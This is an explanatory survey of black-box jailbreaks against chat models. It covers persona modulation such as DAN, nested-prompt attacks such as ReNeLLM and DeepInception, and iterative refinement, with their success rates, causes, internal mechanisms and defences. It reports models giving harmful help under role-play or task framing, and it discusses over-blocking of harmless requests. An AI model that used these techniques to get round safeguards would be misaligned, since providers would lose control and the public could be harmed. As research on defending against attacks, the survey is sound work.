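# Persona, nested-prompt and other black-box jailbreaks of chat models, and what they mean for user-facing safety controls

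## What a black-box jailbreak is, and which safeguards it meets

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a piece of writing from very large amounts of text. Their makers then train them to hold a conversation and to decline certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is black-box when the attacker only sends messages and reads the answers, as any user can.

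Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt recorded in *Jailbroken* (2023) that users had traded jailbreak prompts since the early releases of ChatGPT, and that by April 2023 visitors to a public website were voting for their favourites. In May 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained plans for bombings in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

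For example, a cooking assistant might have a restaurant's secret sauce recipe in its instructions and be trained not to reveal it. If a user asks for the recipe, the assistant politely refuses. The user has jailbroken the assistant if they find another way of asking that gets it to give the ingredients and quantities.

### One message and the safeguards it passes

The first safeguard applies before anyone types the request for the sauce, when the company decides who may have an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists defences against fraudulent sign-ups among the company's protections. What a company knows about an account can also change how the model behaves later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter refusal boundary on cybersecurity for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. OpenAI also sets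 tighter limits on several subjects for users it believes are under 18.

The next safeguard is the input filter, a classifier: a separate model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each to detect one type of harm. When a classifier flags a message, the system can make the answer more cautious instead of blocking the message. It does this by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the conversation. Anthropic stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

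If the message passes the input filter, the chat model either refuses or writes an answer, and an output filter can check that answer before the user sees it. In April 2026, OpenAI described the two filters as separate steps for its image generator. If the input is flagged, the image is not generated, and if the finished image is flagged, it is not shown. The output check matters for jailbreaks because disguising the question often leaves the answer undisguised. A list of ingredients with quantities looks like a recipe whatever story surrounded the request, unless the prompt also gets the model to write the answer in an altered form.

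The last safeguard works after the conversation is over. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, such as twenty rewordings of the sauce question that each look innocent alone. This can lead to a warning or, in severe cases, termination of the account.

Many chat products are built by developers who pay to use another company's model, and these developers can add their own controls. Anthropic advises its business customers to consider requiring accounts, to pass on scrambled user IDs so that it can trace violations, to turn on extra filters, and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. It also suggests limiting users to a fixed set of prompts or documents. For a cooking assistant, whose users seldom need to ask about anything but food, that restriction alone would greatly reduce the opportunity for a jailbreak.

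All of these checks can stop legitimate users. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its added safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Any gain in safety has to be weighed against over-blocking, the refusal or filtering of harmless requests.

### How the model itself learns to refuse

Refusal training happens before a chat model is released. After the model has learned from general text, its developers train it on example conversations and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the chat model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. For a forbidden request, the high-scoring answer is a refusal or a safe partial reply. Companies now add adversarial training, which uses jailbreaks as well as plain requests.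 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes generating training data with attacker models, which are language models that write jailbreak prompts. It reserves other attacker models for testing whether the resistance extends to kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

Safety training gives a chat model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but does not guarantee that it will. The model generates a refusal as it does any other text, word by word, according to what its training has made likely after the text so far. Anything a user adds to that text can change how likely the model is to refuse.

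User-facing controls belong to the product around the model. They act on a person's messages, answers, account or access, so a company can tighten a filter or suspend an account without retraining the model. The system card lists safety training as one layer alongside monitors, access controls and later enforcement. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stricter deployment standard likewise lists classifiers, offline monitoring, rapid response and access controls under separate headings. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two do not share the same weaknesses. The distinction is not absolute, because the stricter boundary for risky accounts is a trained behaviour that a product control switches on.

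The separation between the model and the safeguards around it affects how to read almost any jailbreak result. OpenAI, for example, runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the model alone, without the product's classifiers, and states that these classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain. A successful jailbreak in such a test shows that one layer failed, but not whether the answer would have reached a customer.

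### Where the definition stops

A prompt counts as a jailbreak if it gets the target model (the model being tested) to answer a request that the model would normally refuse when asked plainly. A careful study therefore also sends the requests unaltered, to check whether later harmful answers are due to the jailbreak. When Wei and colleagues did this with two leading models of 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 to none.

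When a model answers a plainly worded harmful question, that is a gap in refusal training and not a jailbreak. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. Two small open models with no added defences gave harmful help on 3.7% and 2.5% of a set of plainly worded harmful questions. Nine published attacks, run on a different set of 50 requests, succeeded 34% of the time on average against an undefended system. The two sets are not comparable item by item, but the difference is wide enough to show that refusing plainly worded harmful questions is poor evidence that a model will resist a jailbreak.

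"Black-box" describes the attacker's access to the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review that now covers 272 studies of prompt security, distinguishes three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A gray-box attacker also gets limited signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a change in the prompt would change the answer, or retrain the model to stop refusing. An attack that uses a second language model to write the prompts is still black-box if the attacker sees only the target model's inputs and outputs. The distinction matters for user-facing controls because a person who runs a downloaded model at home faces no account check, and no filter except one they choose to install.

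Prompt injection differs in where the instruction comes from. In its indirect form, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read on a user's behalf. For example, a food blog might contain hidden text telling the cooking assistant to recommend a certain brand of pan. The user who asks for a summary of the blog is the victim and has done nothing unusual. OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions. The theft of the sauce recipe would count as this if the secrecy rule appeared only in the developer's instructions. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak if, and only if, it gets past an explicit safety policy. That rule is workable, although the black-box jailbreaks of interest here all arrive in the user's own messages.

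### A novelist and a misunderstood cook

Published definitions of a jailbreak tend to mention purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper on filters outside the chat model, describes jailbreaks as prompting strategies that "aim to circumvent safeguards". Purpose is hard to see from a message, and the examples of two ordinary users show why it is a poor test for a jailbreak.

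A novelist might ask a model to speak as a convincing villain. The request looks like a well-known type of jailbreak, but models don't normally refuse to write menace, vanity or a bad conscience, so writing them circumvents nothing. If the villain's monologue contains working instructions that the model would have declined to give directly, the prompt has had the effect of a jailbreak, even if the novelist was sincere. The judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, therefore has to look at what the answer contains rather than its fictional framing.

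A safeguard that instead blocks role-play framing can also block harmless requests. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same framing, so it would have refused the novelist too. Other attacks still got through. For every request in the main test set, at least one of the 28 attacks compared worked on the model.

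The second user asks the cooking assistant for an ordinary tomato sauce recipe, is refused because the question resembles one about the secret sauce, and gets an answer after rewording it. Taken literally, the definition counts this as a jailbreak. More sensibly, "normally refuse" covers only requests that the provider's rules are meant to exclude, so the refusal was over-blocking and the rewording corrected it. But a log shows the same sequence of refusal, rewording and answer for this user as for someone who extracts the secret recipe, and they can't be told apart unless someone reads the requests. Any control that counts refusals per account will therefore have trouble distinguishing them.

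### Four families

Persona modulation steers the model into playing a character that would comply with a request the model itself refuses. A nested prompt places the request inside another task or story, so that it appears to be part of ordinary work. In iterative refinement, the attacker repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers, often with the help of an attacker model. A simple rewrite rewords a request without changing its meaning and needs no elaborate scenario, and the user may also just ask again. Hong and colleagues describe a fifth family, gradual escalation, in which each message in a conversation goes slightly further than the last. It raises questions about long conversations that the other four do not, and is outside the scope of the comparison.

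### Why trained refusals give way

The most influential account of these failures comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two causes.

They call one of them competing objectives. Training rewards the cooking assistant for following instructions and staying with the user's task, and it also rewards keeping the recipe secret. Most conversations never bring these goals into conflict, but a prompt can do so by setting up a scene in which a cooperative partner would naturally share the recipe. The model then can't both continue the scene well and refuse. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training formula itself. The formula for InstructGPT, GPT-4's predecessor, rewards the model for preferred answers and for continuing to predict ordinary text, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the model it started as. Safety is only one part of what this formula optimizes, and more data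 does not remove the other parts.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Suppose the assistant learned to guard the recipe only from plain questions in everyday English, while its general training covered a far wider range of writing. If a request for the recipe arrives in a form that only the general training covered, the assistant can still understand it but may not refuse.

The experiments in *Jailbroken* indirectly support both ideas. When the researchers changed the decisive instruction in two attacks built on competing objectives but kept the general form, GPT-4's harmful answers fell from 22% of requests to 6% for one attack and from 25% to none for the other. Consistent with mismatched generalization, GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to requests in a certain text encoding. It gave harmful answers to 34% of them, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only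 3%, mostly because it could not understand them. Similarly, Hong and colleagues report that in current tests a low attack success rate sometimes means that the model failed to carry out an altered request, not that it was safer.

Persona modulation fits competing objectives best, since the pressure to comply comes from staying in character. Simple rewrites fit mismatched generalization. Nested prompts plausibly exploit both weaknesses, because the model is trying to complete the surrounding task, which also makes the request look unlike the examples from refusal training. Iterative refinement is a search method that can find prompts exploiting either weakness. Repeating the same request fits neither very well. It can work because chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model that is likely to refuse will sometimes not do so.

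It is unclear how fully this account explains jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models they tested, and two years later *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair of causes a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure insufficiently understood. Whatever the details, if a filter is a weaker model than the one it guards, the chat model will be able to interpret some requests that the filter cannot. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they named safety-capability parity. This applies to the classifiers around a chat model as much as to the model's own safety training.

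## Persona modulation: asking the model to be someone else

In persona modulation, a user asks the model to play a character who will give an answer the model would otherwise refuse. A user who wants the recipe for the secret sauce might ask the cooking assistant to play a chef who believes no recipe should be private, then ask the chef for it. The user states the request openly and changes only who appears to answer it.

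### Which role-play counts

Most role-play, like the novelist's villain, gets nothing from the model that it would otherwise withhold, so it is not a jailbreak.

Developers assign characters too, usually in the system prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, call such personas a common element of prompts. The company behind the cooking assistant might give it a name and a patient manner. A character sets the product's tone, and the right one can make the model safer. In tests described in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), assigning the role of a safety monitor raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Companion apps build the whole product around an assigned character, and their main risk is to the person using them.

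The best-known jailbreak persona is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The people sharing them had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks, which the researchers grouped by similar wording into 131 clusters. The earliest and most widely spread of the large clusters contained the original DAN prompt, which told ChatGPT to act as a character free of its maker's rules. This cluster first appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against its prompts.

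DAN is a crude form of persona modulation. It used the same character for every request, with no personality beyond its lack of rules, while later researchers wrote a separate persona for each request. Many of the other prompts in the collection relied on different tricks or combined several.

When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also asked ChatGPT to play a character. A filter based only on a prompt's topic would have trouble separating the two groups.

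### The 2023 experiment

Writing a persona by hand takes time. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (November 2023), Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues had a language model do it instead. The models they targeted are long out of date, but people still cite the paper's figures.

GPT-4 was the attacker model, the main target and the judge. For each of 43 categories of content that providers' rules forbade, it wrote one test question, five personas likely to answer that question, and three prompts for each persona. The researchers ran every prompt three times, which gave 45 answers per category and 1,935 per target model. As a baseline, they asked each question 20 times without a persona. They sent the same prompts to Anthropic's Claude 2 and to Vicuna-33B, an open model.

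| Target model | Judged harmful, no persona | Judged harmful, with persona | Increase in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | 42.25 | 185 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 59.63 | 44 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 35.69 | 156 |

The paper swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B in one sentence, but its figures for each category show that Claude 2 had the higher rate.

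The percentages count single answers, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. A determined user can try many times and keep whatever works. Out of 45 answers per category, GPT-4 gave at least one that was judged harmful in 37 of the 43 categories (86%), and Claude 2 did so in 42.

Producing the 45 answers for one category cost less than $3 and took less than ten minutes. Shah and colleagues estimated that a successful attack took a person one to four hours working alone, or 10 to 30 minutes correcting the attacker model's drafts. The fully automatic version took seconds per attempt but worked less well.

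Claude 2's 61% is the only one of the three results obtained with messages that any user could have typed. For GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B, the personas went into the system prompt, which a developer with programming access can write but the user of a finished app normally can't. Claude 2 did not accept system prompts at the time, so its personas went into the user's message.

### How much weight "185 times" can bear

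The paper's abstract highlights that harmful answers from GPT-4 became 185 times more common. That multiple is calculated correctly, but it rests on only two harmful baseline answers, or 0.23% of 860 (20 answers in each of 43 categories). One more harmful answer in the baseline would have cut the multiple to about 120, and one fewer would have doubled it. A standard 95% confidence interval for two cases in 860 runs from roughly 0.03% to 0.84%, which corresponds to a multiple between 50 and 1,500. Claude 2 had the highest rate of harmful answers but the smallest multiple, because its baseline contained about twelve harmful answers. The increase in percentage points is a much steadier measure, and it is large for all three models.

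The judge, GPT-4, also made errors, mostly in the other direction, by missing harmful answers. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, they found that 91% of those GPT-4 had flagged as harmful were harmful, but that it had missed about a third of the harmful ones. If those error rates held for GPT-4's own persona answers, the true share of harmful answers would be about 59% rather than the measured 42%. Shah and colleagues reasonably describe their results as a lower bound on harmful text.

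Harmful text is a broad category, though, and many of the test questions were mild. GPT-4 wrote them, and its safeguards stopped it from writing very explicit ones. The question for sexism asked about the roles of men and women in society, and the one for genocide asked for thoughts on population control. Any chat model will answer the sexism question. The model gave an acceptable answer without a persona and a bigoted one in character, which the judge correctly marked as harmful. Some of these cases hardly qualify as jailbreaks, because the persona changed the opinion the model voiced but didn't get it to provide dangerous information it would otherwise refuse to give.

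The result still matters because a company has good reason to stop its product from writing propaganda on request. The researchers also got GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a drug and a bomb when a person guided the conversation. Those are selected examples without a success rate, so they show that a persona could get practical knowledge out of the model in 2023, but not how often.

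The figures also don't describe a complete product, because the researchers left the optional moderation services switched off. It is hard to say how much difference moderation would have made. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on answers to their collected prompts and found that it lowered the attack success rate by only 9 percentage points. It might have done better against openly hateful monologues, the kind of text such services were built to catch.

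### Which subjects gave way

Averaged over the three models, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 96% for promoting xenophobia to zero for promoting cannibalism. It was also high for supporting child labour (86%), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%). It was low for encouraging self-harm or suicide (16%), publishing someone's private details, known as doxing (11%), malware (10%) and theft (3%).

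Most of the highest-scoring categories are attitudes that a character can express, while several of the lowest call for instructions or concern acts that refusal training covered heavily. The scores only partly support the idea that personas elicit opinions more easily than practical help, because tax evasion scored 67% and advice on illegal activities 62%. Each category was also tested with a single question, so a low score may reflect an awkward question as much as a strong safeguard.

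The models differed sharply on some subjects. Support for terrorist activities appeared in 73% of Claude 2's answers and 9% of GPT-4's. For genocide, the figures were 67% and 2%. An average across models is therefore a poor guide to how any one product will respond.

A later test suggests that the weakness persisted in newer models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) drew 1,100 pairs of personas and questions from the earlier team's material and ran them on three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models were given the question alone. The source material included explicit requests for criminal tactics, so mild questions are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The personas were again in the system prompt, and results on open models don't show how a current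 commercial product would respond.

### When the refusals disappear but the harm does not arrive

A model can stop refusing harmful requests without helping with them. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 520 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and 1,200 requests from TrustLLM that were already phrased as jailbreaks. A suitable persona in the system prompt eliminated almost all refusals. The researchers then added defensive instructions to see how many refusals would return.

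| Share of requests refused | GPT-4o-mini, plain requests | GPT-4o, plain requests | GPT-4o-mini, jailbreak phrasing | GPT-4o, jailbreak phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.7% | 99.2% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| Persona | 1.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Persona, plus an instruction not to adopt bad characters | 5.0% | 48.5% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Persona, plus an instruction to put safety first | 18.5% | 16.2% | 26.6% | 11.2% |

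Defensive instructions are about the easiest control for a developer to add, but they helped unevenly here. Telling the model not to take on a bad character recovered almost half of GPT-4o's refusals on plain requests but hardly any of GPT-4o-mini's. No instruction came close to restoring the original rates. Having another model reword the persona before it reached the target worked somewhat better on GPT-4o-mini, but raised refusals only to 22–30%.

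Yet on the plain requests, the answers were barely more harmful than before. The share a judge rated unsafe rose from 4.8% to 5.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.7% to 4.4% for GPT-4o. The models no longer declined outright, but they mostly avoided the harmful content. On the requests with jailbreak phrasing, the increase was larger, from 22.5% to 28.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 25.7% to 33.5% for GPT-4o.

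These results differ markedly from the 2023 figure of 42%. The models, personas and judges all differed, so no single cause can account for the gap. The test questions probably matter a good deal, since a character can more easily give a hateful answer to a mild question about society than produce instructions the model has learned to avoid. A company that measures its safeguards by counting refusals would have seen refusals collapse here, while one that checked the content of answers would have seen little change.

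### What happens inside the model

Several studies from 2026 look for the cause inside open models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find how a model represents refusal, researchers average the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is called a direction. Researchers can measure how strongly the direction is present, strengthen or remove it, and see whether the answer changes.

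Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared matched harmful and harmless requests with and without role-play. Across four models and two test sets, refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

Measurements suggest that the model still detects harmful requests under role-play, rather than being distracted by the character. The researchers measured the contrast between harmful and harmless requests at two places, the words of the request and the point just before the answer begins. A score of 1 meant the contrast was as strong as without role-play, and 0 meant it was absent. In the later layers of three models, on requests where role-play had removed the refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. On requests that the models still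 refused, the score just before the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

So the model still represents the request as harmful, but this information has much less influence on how the answer opens. That fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalization, since the model still recognises the request. When the researchers restored the missing signal without changing the prompt, refusals returned, which is evidence that the signal helps cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

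The drop in refusals may not be due to role-play alone. In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a standard system message and the role-play requests did not. Gemma, which accepts no system message, showed the same internal pattern.

Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared their activations in each role with those when they responded normally. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default helpful assistant. In a test on Qwen 3 32B, the further an earlier role had moved the model from that default, the more often it answered harmful questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default character seems to make bad behaviour possible, and the particular role then affects whether it happens.

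The team also tried limiting how far the activations could move from the assistant's usual range. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. Only someone who runs the model can apply such a limit, so it isn't available to developers who rent access from a provider.

### Why stronger refusal was not enough

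If role-play weakens the refusal signal, the obvious remedy is to strengthen it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a small open model, whenever a detector flagged a prompt as harmful. The attack success rate fell from 87.0% to 16.5% for a fictional framing and from 98.0% to 5.0% for another published attack. The intervention was least effective against persona role-play, where the rate fell from 81.5% to 30.0%.

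With the signal strengthened, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but some then went back into character and complied because the persona was still in the conversation. In Mistral-7B, a different open model, the same treatment instead raised the success rate of role-play from 63.5% to 78.0%.

The persona had its own direction, separate from refusal. In a simplified version of the Falcon-Mamba test, 38.0% of the attacks succeeded when only refusal was strengthened, and 79.5% succeeded when only the persona was suppressed. Doing both lowered the rate to 17.5%. Mistral started with a higher success rate, 86.0%, and the combination helped it less, lowering the rate to 51.0%.

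Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a similar separation by adding a "compliant" character directly to the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. Strengthening refusal in an early layer did almost nothing, but strengthening it in later layers restored some of the lost refusals. Removing the persona direction in a late layer restored refusals to 96.8%, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. The persona and refusal directions were only weakly opposed, so the persona is not simply refusal in reverse. Their similarity scores were −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in a Qwen model, where −1 would mean exact opposites.

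The fall to 1.6% overstates the practical danger, because only 42% of the altered model's answers were real compliance, while 56% were incoherent or only partly harmful. Editing activations may also not imitate what a prompt does. According to *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a personality set by a system prompt leaves the model's activations aligned with refusal, while one added by internal editing pushes them away from it. Tests of actual role-play prompts are therefore a better guide to what users can do, though they too come mostly from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

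Internal repairs can also cause over-blocking. One of the edits Chowdhury and colleagues used to restore refusal raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) instead proposes training a safe role into the model's parameters, so that its tendency to adopt roles helps keep it safe.

Any product with a harm detector can already use a much simpler measure, which is to return a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. Bosco and Srinivasan found that this protected the model as well as their internal adjustment did. Refusal rates on harmless requests chosen to look dangerous were also nearly the same, at 47.5% for the fixed message and 46.3% for the adjustment, compared with 32.5% for the unprotected model. A fixed message prevents the model from starting to refuse and then answering in character, but it depends entirely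 on the detector, and monitors can miss persona conversations.

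## Nested prompts: a request placed inside another task

A nested prompt places a forbidden request inside an ordinary task. Someone trying to learn what is in the secret sauce might ask the cooking assistant to complete a restaurant's allergy sheet, where the sauce is one of twenty lines. This looks like normal work for a cooking assistant. Unlike persona modulation, which changes who seems to be speaking, nesting changes what job the model seems to be doing.

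Most nested requests are harmless. People routinely paste contracts and unfinished reports into chat models and ask for corrections or a translation. As with role-play, a filter that blocked all nested requests would block these too.

The two families can overlap in fiction. If a user asks for a story in which an old chef teaches an apprentice to make the sauce, the request for the recipe is nested inside the task of writing a story. If the chef narrates in the first person, the prompt is also persona modulation, because the model is speaking as a character with no reason to keep the secret. One way to separate the two effects is to remove one part at a time. If the assistant still gives away the recipe when a neutral narrator replaces the chef, the story was enough on its own. The difference matters when choosing a defence, because an instruction not to take on bad characters might stop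 the chef but wouldn't apply to an allergy sheet.

### The ReNeLLM experiment

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, November 2023) describes ReNeLLM, a program that automates nesting. The program has a language model reword a harmful request, checks that the new version is still harmful, and puts it inside an ordinary task of a kind common in training data.

The researchers tested five models on the 520 requests in AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured success with one nested prompt per request and with six, where a request counted as a success if any of the six worked. The table also gives results for requests involving physical harm, which had the lowest one-prompt success rate on every model.

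| Target model | All requests, one prompt | All requests, any of six | Physical harm, one prompt | Physical harm, any of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 69.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 58.9% | 96.0% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 90.0% | 99.8% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Claude 2 | 69.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% | 84.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 95.8% | 34.2% | 74.4% |

Providers have long since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe current ones, and even for 2023 they need careful reading. "One prompt" can take several calls to a target model, because the program tries a nested prompt and starts again if the judge finds no harmful answer. Ding and colleagues ran this search against Claude 2 and then sent the resulting prompts to the other models. The judge also used a fairly low standard, since it checked only whether an answer contained harmful content, not whether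 that content would help anyone.

Refusal training seems to have held for some physical-harm requests. If each of six prompts had an independent 41.0% chance against GPT-4, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time. The measured rate was 82.1%, so some requests must have been much harder than others, and extra prompts helped less with those.

Malware was among the easiest subjects, with one-prompt success rates of 65.8% on GPT-4 and 76.6% on Claude 2. In the persona experiment, it was among the hardest, at 10%. The two experiments used different questions and scoring, but the contrast makes sense because a character naturally expresses opinions rather than producing the finished product that a work task calls for.

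Neither rewording the request nor nesting it inside another task was enough on its own against the stronger models. Two kinds of rewording, tested without nesting, succeeded at most 1.6% of the time. Nesting the original request inside one kind of task worked 95.4% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only 14.8% on GPT-4, 11.4% on Claude 2 and 0.6% on Llama 2 7B.

### Why the outer task wins

Ding and colleagues think the model gives the outer task priority over checking the request inside it. The model has learned to refuse a plain request for the sauce recipe, but the allergy sheet is a legitimate task, and the model completes it. This is a version of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues describe.

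The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers estimated how strongly each word of the prompt influenced the model's output, but only for one request. The harmful words were among the influential ones when the request was made plainly, but the words of the outer task had more influence when it was nested. This example can illustrate the explanation but isn't enough to establish it, and a word's influence on the output doesn't show what the model prioritized.

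Ding and colleagues used GPT-4 as a filter, asking it only to classify nested prompts as harmful or harmless, and this lowered the attack success rate by 89.4 percentage points. Yet GPT-4 often gave harmful answers when asked to carry out the tasks in such prompts. It could recognise the harm when classification was its only task, much as the models studied by Chowdhury and colleagues still registered a harmful request under role-play.

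GPT-3.5, by contrast, lowered the attack's success rate by only 17.7 points when used as a classifier, although it had lowered the success rates of three older attacks by 50.8 to 86.0 points. The disguise seems to have hidden the harm from this weaker model as well as changing its priorities.

### Telling the model to put safety first

If nested prompts work because of how the model prioritizes its tasks, telling it what to prioritize should make them less effective. Ding and colleagues tested this by adding different instructions to the nested prompts and measuring how many still succeeded.

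| Instruction added | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be useful | 95.9% | 74.7% | 50.3% | 77.4% |
| Be safe and useful | 94.8% | 48.4% | 15.8% | 54.9% |
| Put safety first | 82.1% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Put safety first and scrutinise the request | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The difference between the second and third rows best supports their account. Both instructions mention safety, but only the third row's ranks it above usefulness, and that ranking cut successful attacks on GPT-4 by nine tenths. GPT-3.5 improved greatly only when the instruction also told it to examine the request, which fits its poor performance as a classifier.

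Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, arrived at the same idea at about the same time. Their instructions cut the success rate of jailbreaks on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%. Training Llama 2 13B with the same priority cut the rate from 71.0% to 6.6%, and training without any jailbreak examples still halved it.

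These are large effects for a few added sentences, but the figures count only the attacks stopped. A model told to be suspicious of every request may also refuse the legitimate allergy sheet, and a test containing only attacks can't detect that. The remedy also doesn't work reliably against other families of attack. In the 2025 persona tests, a similar instruction restored fewer than half of the lost refusals.

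Retraining on nested prompts did little to protect a model when the task was less like the one used in training. Ding and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B to put safety first, using harmful examples set in one kind of task. On a second, similar task, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, but on a third, less similar one, it was still 88.1%. The model had learned to be careful with certain kinds of task, but not with harmful requests hidden in tasks generally, which is another case of mismatched generalization.

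Existing filters did little. The researchers took 368 nested prompts that had succeeded on every model and tried three safeguards:

- OpenAI's moderation service caught none of them. Ding and colleagues blamed its narrow list of subjects and a weak underlying model.
- A filter that looks for unnatural text stopped 4.1%, because nested prompts are mostly readable.
- A third method deletes words at random, several times over, and blocks the prompt if the shortened versions draw enough refusals. It stopped 24% to 28%, but Ding and colleagues considered it too slow for real products.

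### Stories inside stories

*DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) nests requests in fiction instead of office work. The model writes a story whose characters invent further stories, and the characters discuss the harmful request. This is the mixed case of a character inside a story, and Li and colleagues credit the method's success to the model's skill at playing people.

DeepInception compares nesting a harmful request in fiction to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants were willing to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an authority told them to. The comparison is loose, and the paper also gives a plainer explanation, that a story already heading towards the forbidden material makes that material a more likely continuation. To test this, the researchers took harmful answers from another model and found that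 Llama 2 assigned them a higher probability after nested fiction than after a plain request.

DeepInception's main figures, 41.6% for GPT-4 and 46.4% for GPT-4o, are average harmfulness scores, not success rates. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the grades to percentages, apparently with the lowest grade equal to 20%. On that scale, GPT-4's 41.6% is about 2 out of 5. On requests from JailbreakBench, the same method scored 22.6% on GPT-4 and 22.8% on GPT-4o, barely above the minimum.

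One would expect a low average from fiction, because a story has to be plausible to its reader but the methods in it don't have to work. The old chef can reach for the herb his grandmother grew behind the house, and the scene is complete without a single quantity. The model has not refused, but the user still can't make the sauce. Li and colleagues' own demonstration on OpenAI's o1 has the same flaw. When asked through nested fiction how to cut down a stop sign, the model described a robotic arm with a "nanotechnology-enhanced blade". The researchers present this as a detailed plan, but it would be little help to anyone trying to cut down a stop sign.

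Jailbreaks in general seem to make a model's answers worse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran 37 of them on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behaviour. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Fiction can still contain exact facts. When Li and colleagues automated follow-up questions about the story, the JailbreakBench scores rose to 42.0% for GPT-4 and 57.4% for GPT-4o, so a vague first answer doesn't mean the conversation is harmless.

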